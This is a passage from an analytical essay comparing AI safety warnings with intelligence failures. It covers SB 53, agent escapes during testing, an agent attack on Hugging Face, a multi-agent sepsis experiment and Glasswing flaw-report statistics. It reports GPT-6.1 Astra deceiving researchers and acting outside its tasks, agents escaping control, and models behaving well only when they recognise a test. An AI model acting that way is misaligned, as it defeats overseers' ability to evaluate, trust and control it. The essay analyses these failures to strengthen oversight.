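There were apparently many smaller incidents to learn from. California's lawsuit, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes one set of public disclosures. If the lawsuit's numbers are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents at most, though some of the 80 may have been trivial. A duty to report every escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt, would let officials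 see whether escapes were becoming more frequent or more serious. It would also bring them many reports that needed no response.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). These changes came only after the attack, just as Israel and America made most of their reforms after they were attacked.

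Indicators can also go out of date. Israel kept watching for Egyptian bombers after Egypt had adopted a plan that did not need them. SB 53 covers models based on the computing power used to train them, which is fairly easy to measure but only a rough guide to what they can do. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, the law will not cover those models. Its drafters anticipated this and required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

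### How much danger justifies a delay

The action threshold in the Israeli case was the cost of responding divided by the loss it would prevent. When a company holds back a model in response to a warning, most of the cost is lost sales and ground lost to competitors. But much of the possible harm from releasing it would fall on other people, so the company's action threshold is higher than the public would choose.

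Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would lose 1 unit by delaying a release and nobody else would lose anything. A serious failure would cause losses of 100, of which the company would bear 10. If the company counts all the harm, it should delay when the probability of failure is above 1 percent. If it counts only its own losses, it will delay only when the probability is above 10 percent. At 5 percent, it would therefore release the model even though delay would be better overall. Israel's government did not face quite this problem in 1973, because the country that paid for mobilization would also suffer the attack. SB 53 requires companies to publish how they set their thresholds, but it does not require them to choose the thresholds the public would choose.

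In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026). According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by Gangwar (2026), the model did not follow instructions during tests, tried to deceive researchers and tried to act outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had been planning an October launch, and people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

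This looks like a warning that worked. It met both of Dahl's conditions, since the tests produced specific evidence about one model and the company's leaders accepted that evidence. The leaders could also respond effectively by not releasing the model, a decision they could make without another organization's help and reverse later.

The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under more pressure. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. The attack on Hugging Face had happened only two months earlier, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of the company that same month. Dahl found that officials in New York were more willing to listen after the 1993 bombing, and something similar may have happened here. Outsiders also do not know where OpenAI set its threshold or how many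 models had narrowly passed, a limitation similar to one in Dahl's study of failed terrorist plots.

Shelving a model also protects people only from what customers might do with it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running experimental models inside the company. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, canceling the launch did not remove the danger of a similar attack.

### Who has to answer

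SB 53 specifies who receives incident reports from developers but not who must act on them. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports and may forward them to legislators, the governor or the federal government. LawAI finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have. The agencies at the July 5, 2001, meeting similarly received a warning without being told who had to act on it.

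Companies have to describe their internal governance, but they choose who makes the decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group made recommendations and the company's leadership decided. That makes someone responsible for a release, but in the July attack, someone needed to be able to notice that an experiment was going wrong and stop it. California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and did not monitor its experiments adequately.

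The former intelligence officer whose Cipher Brief piece criticized the response to the Ukraine warning recommends making someone "by title" responsible for turning warnings into action, and measuring how well they do it. He was writing about governments and large companies, not AI. Flight 253 shows why the responsibility should belong to a particular person or office, not just an institution.

Historians cannot rerun the Mihdhar case with someone in charge, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, ran a comparable experiment many times with AI agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the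 average cost to $1,000.

Nobody could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so differences between the team and the single agent came from how the work was organized. The researchers used five models from the AI company Anthropic and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

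With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, programs built by teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the weakest two. The researchers then tried several ways of closing it. The table gives the estimated gain over an ordinary team, with all the models taken together:

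| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change anyone's files. The manager also wrote a document stating the safety requirements before dividing up the work. A lead alone helped on average, but the effect was inconsistent on two of the models. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level. The group chat's gain was small enough to be chance.

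Several other remedies did not reliably help. The researchers told all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the system's safety, and James Pavitt told the 9/11 Commission something similar about the CIA. They had AI agents review one another's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems. They also required programmers to refer concerns to the manager, as the FBI agent in Minneapolis had to refer his to headquarters. Unlike that FBI agent, the safety lead had the authority to fix the problem directly.

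To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts of each run. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that patients would come to harm and tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the single agent's advantage shrank by 84 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The safety lead's advantage shrank by 76 percent, which suggests that the lead helped mainly by getting someone to check and act. The document's advantage shrank by only 6 percent, so it probably helped by making each programmer more cautious.

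Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. They compare it with research on bystanders in emergencies and on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The comparison with September 11 is looser, but the experiment supports the commission's argument for putting someone in charge of the whole case.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this experiment. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, so hindsight could have affected its judgments of the agents, although it had to quote evidence for each one. In a second task, building a news recommender that would avoid misinformation, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and diffusion of responsibility consistently helped explain it for only one model. The safety gained from having a safety lead also costs money, because catching more sepsis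 cases is more expensive. And executives who receive a warning have careers and competitors to think about, unlike the agents in the experiment. The results apply more directly to companies that give safety work to teams of AI agents.

### A response that can keep up

After the July attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring. SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident, six times as long as the attack lasted. A report on that schedule could help prevent the next attack but could not stop one in progress, so the company has to have its immediate response ready. The Cipher Brief recommends rehearsing such decisions, which takes little effort compared with the harm a surprise can do. As Clarke's 1998 exercise with a hijacked jet showed, somebody then has to fix the problems the rehearsal reveals.

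A response also needs enough people to carry it out. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos models to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws itself to the maintainers of open-source projects, the people who look after software that anyone may use and modify. These are very specific warnings, often identifying the exact part of a program that is at fault. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of what happens to them:

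| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside review, so the figures do not all cover the same group of findings. About one in eight reported flaws had a fix. A separate public ledger of individual findings listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The two counts of fixes differ by a factor of almost three, but both are far below the number of reports.

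Findings also queue before they reach the maintainers. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026), the company said that after six months it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". At roughly 1,000 reviews a month, it would take more than two years to review the findings still waiting in November, even if the models found nothing new.

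AI has greatly sped up collection, the first step of the warning chain, but not the work of the people who must interpret the findings and act on them. A software maintainer may believe every report and still lack the time to fix the flaws. Better detection would then mostly add to the backlog.

The numbers probably understate the project's benefits. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without announcing them. Patches also take time. The security firm VulnCheck counted 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited, but an attacker with a similar model could find the same unfixed flaws.

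Under its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic contacts a project before sending it many vulnerability reports and tries to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting are exempt. Officials who receive AI incident reports will need a similar way to put urgent cases first, or an important one may wait behind hundreds of minor ones.

### What happens after a false alarm

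The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. But Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports, and that of the 34 he had analyzed by November, 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor. The two results need not conflict, because maintainers can also receive reports that no outside firm has checked, and cURL is only one project.

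A false-alarm rate of 56 percent does not justify ignoring the reports. In the invented example about mobilization, responding was worthwhile even though more than nine in ten alarms were false. If checking a report took two hours, Stenberg would have spent about four and a half hours for each of the 15 reports he did not reject. That is little time to spend finding a serious flaw, but a lot for a trivial one. A warning should therefore include estimates of how serious the problem is and how likely it is to be real.

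It also matters who bears the burden of false alarms. Anthropic can send thousands of reports with little effort, while the maintainers spend their own time checking them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck complains that the work is shifting to the people Glasswing promised to help. Inside an AI company, employees may instead have an incentive not to raise alarms, because anyone who delays a launch over a faulty test has visibly cost the company money. The Cipher Brief recommends that senior leaders defend subordinates who acted prudently on sound intelligence when the worst did not happen. It describes this as its hardest recommendation because it requires a change of culture.

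SB 53 gives some protection to companies whose honest warnings prove wrong, because its ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Confidential reporting also saves a company from public embarrassment over a doubtful case, but it makes it harder for outsiders to learn how often alarms are false. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give legislators and the governor a yearly report with anonymous totals. The totals would be more useful if they included reports that came to nothing.

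Companies can also start with less disruptive responses, as Israel could have done by calling up a few key units. Pausing one experiment for a night disrupts much less work than canceling a product, so an engineer should be able to do it on much weaker evidence and without a senior executive's permission.

### Where the comparison with intelligence fails

Unlike the CIA when it warned about al Qaeda, an AI company builds and sells the thing it is warning about. It also runs many of the tests and decides what to do with the results. One advantage is that the warning does not have to pass between rival agencies. OpenAI could test GPT-6.1 Astra and shelve it without persuading anybody outside the company. But a company may also test less carefully for problems it would rather not find, or keep the results to itself.

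The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). California's lawsuit alleges more broadly that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. Neither claim has been proven. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but LawAI notes that the law does not protect those evaluators from retaliation. Giving outsiders more of the testing would make it more independent, but they would then have to get their warnings to someone with the power to act.

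Another difference is that nobody has a good base rate for AI disasters. Israeli analysts could at least count how many of Egypt's exercises had ended without a war. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes, and a clean record tells them less than it seems to. Suppose each new model had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of getting through 300 models without one would be

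0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

A record of 300 safe models would be decent evidence that the risk per model was below 1 percent. It would provide almost no evidence about whether the risk was below 0.1 percent, and even a 0.1 percent risk could be too high if the harm were large enough. New models also differ from old ones, so even a long record may not apply to them. This is another reason to count near misses, which are more common than disasters and can reveal a change in risk sooner.

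A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. Egypt hid preparations for an attack inside a military exercise, whereas a dangerous model might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. This could happen without any hostile plan, since the model's training might have taught it to behave well only in situations that look like tests.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A test catches 90 percent of dangerous models that do not recognize it, and safe models always pass. If no model recognizes the test, passing it lowers the probability of danger from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Now suppose that dangerous models recognize the test 80 percent of the time and then always pass. They would pass 82 percent of the time overall, and the probability of danger after a pass would be

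(0.10 × 0.82) / (0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90) ≈ 8 percent

The test would have told the evaluator very little. The weapons inspectors' empty sites in Iraq raised the same difficulty.

Unlike any intelligence service in these cases, AI companies can run the same model many times and change one circumstance at a time, as Srinivasan and colleagues did with their teams. The companies could also test their staff by planting realistic warnings and measuring how many reached someone with the authority to act, and how quickly. Such drills would have to be hard to tell from real incidents, or employees might respond well only to the drills.
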